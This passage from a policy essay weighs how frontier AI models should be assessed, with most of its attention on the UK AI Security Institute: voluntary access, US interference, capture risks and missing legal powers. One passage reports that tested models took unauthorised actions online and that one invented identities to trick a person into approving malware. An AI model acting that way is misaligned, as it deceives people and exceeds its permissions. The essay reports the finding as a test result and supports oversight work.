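Trout prefers a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would pay for the others' accidents and so want them to be careful, and no single company would control the board. The members would also know far more about AI than an ordinary insurer does. But there are only a handful of developers, so they might agree not to be too strict with one another. A mutual would also have to see its members' most valuable secrets, which they wouldn't want their rivals to learn.

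### When public bodies should do the work

Private insurance can't cover the largest disasters, and Weil wants public oversight of those risks. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing systems, most of them American, to work out which assessments a government should carry out itself. Three of them certify aircraft, radio equipment and medical software, and three check cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The other three are audits of company accounts, the monitoring of financial securities, and audits of large online platforms in the European Union.

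For each system, they scored how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify claims, how sensitive the information was, how specialised auditors had to be, how concentrated the industry was and how much the public cared. They then compared these scores with the role of public bodies. Governments did more of the auditing where risks were serious, information was sensitive and there were few companies, as in nuclear security and aviation. Private auditors did most of it for company accounts and radio equipment, where there are too many firms or products for officials to check each one.

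Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step procedure. A policymaker first asks how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or checking them exposes dangerous information, the auditor should be a public body or an expert appointed by one. The policymaker then asks who has the skills and staff to do the work efficiently, which favours private auditors when there are many similar audits. Finally, the policymaker chooses the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

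For AI, this leads to a division of labour. Public bodies would take part directly in the most sensitive tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings or look for abilities that threaten national security. Private firms, under government oversight, would check companies' management and security and run standard tests that need only ordinary access. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a place like the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of staff, many of them technical specialists, and legal rights to information held by developers and private auditors.

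The FRONTIER Act would do almost the opposite by giving the hardest judgement, whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate, to private verifiers. The two ideas could be combined fairly easily if officials hired the verifiers themselves for the most dangerous risks and charged developers a levy, much as researchers in Gujarat paid auditors from a central fund. Stein and colleagues consider experts appointed this way suitable for critical audits, but warn that such experts often have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting work.

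The comparison shows what governments do, but Stein and colleagues state that they didn't measure whether the systems were effective. They assume that an audit works better when the auditor's strengths match the industry's needs. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they judged public concern by counting Google News results, and based the staffing estimate on an American AI industry worth $25 billion, its size in 2024.

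The missing evidence matters because a system can look public and still rely on the company's staff for the most important checks. Aviation is one of their main examples of heavy public involvement, but the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### The UK AI Security Institute

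Britain has become the leading example of a government that tests frontier models itself. Its AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, is a taxpayer-funded part of a government department. Developers let it test models before release, but no law requires them to.

The institute does publish bad news about the companies it depends on for access. In August 2026, it reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests, according to CSIS. In one test, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update containing hidden malware. An assessor anxious to please the companies could have described the incident much more vaguely.

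According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute has found dozens of weaknesses in models before their release. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. Shared software makes it easier for a second team to repeat a test, as engineers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

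Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute has recruited leading researchers despite offering lower salaries than private companies. Some people will take less money to work on a public mission with early access to the newest models. If the institute lost that access, it would lose part of its appeal to recruits as well as its main source of evidence.

### Access by permission

That danger became real in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the aim was to secure the country's own systems first "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already released a model called Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to the institute.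 Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company hadn't submitted a model for testing.

The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October, 17 days after the restriction became public, the Telegraph reported that developers could share models with the institute again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction had a sensible security reason, since a model that is good at finding software flaws could endanger American systems before anyone fixed them. But the episode showed that the institute can lose access without offending any developer.

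For the institute, as for METR, V in the first section's inequality is the value of access. Developers can take that access away, and so can the American government. A harsh report might annoy the developer, as well as a government that wants its companies to succeed. Nobody has shown that the institute softened a report to avoid annoying either one.

British ministers have their own interests too. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out a large programme to promote AI companies and protect the country from threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The same plan expands the budget of the institute that tests both companies' models. Ministers therefore have a reason to stay on good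 terms with the companies while controlling the institute's budget.

Ministers can also influence which risks the institute examines. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. These are important subjects, and the institute's work may have changed less than its name. But a later minister could narrow its focus further, and evaluators with a narrow remit can miss dangers as easily when a government sets that remit as when a company does.

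Critics of public assessment often warn of capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to watch. A House of Lords committee described a "real and growing" risk of this in AI, according to SCL, a British association for technology law. Job moves can lead to capture. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, which she called "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA is a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. It doesn't test frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about the institute. But the institute hires from a small field in which developers pay much more, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, a company it may have to assess.

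A public body can handle some of these conflicts better than a private one. Parliament can question its managers, and MPs like Onwurah can publicly demand an explanation. Nobody has a similar right to question METR or Accenture about their work for Anthropic. But this depends on politicians paying attention, and secrecy about security can keep them from learning enough to ask the right questions.

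### A legal right to test

MPs have worried for years that the institute's access to models is voluntary. In May 2024, the Commons science committee expressed "major concern" that the institute couldn't access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the government agreed that it needed AI legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. That July, an MP asked whether ministers would give the institute legal powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

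Britain still has no law on frontier AI safety. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, check safety claims independently or stop a release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when the institute and a developer disagree about a model's safety. A developer can currently release a model even if the institute reports that it is dangerous.

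A right of access would protect the institute from the loss of goodwill and lower V, because the institute could write a harsh report and still see the next model. But access alone isn't enough. The Federal Reserve's examiners could inspect Silicon Valley Bank whenever they wanted, and still took too long to act on what they found. The law would also need to give someone a deadline for responding to the institute's warnings.

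Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that, besides testing models before release, the institute help set requirements for private assessors in sensitive areas such as power and water, and that Britain's accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to help British assessment firms grow, which is riskier because a body that has to promote these firms may find it awkward to announce that one of them did poor work.

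The larger difficulty is that Britain has jurisdiction over very little of the industry, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Parliament could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, and a developer that wanted British customers would probably comply. It would be much harder to make an American company hand over a model it used only in its own offices in California, or to insist on seeing it if the White House objected.
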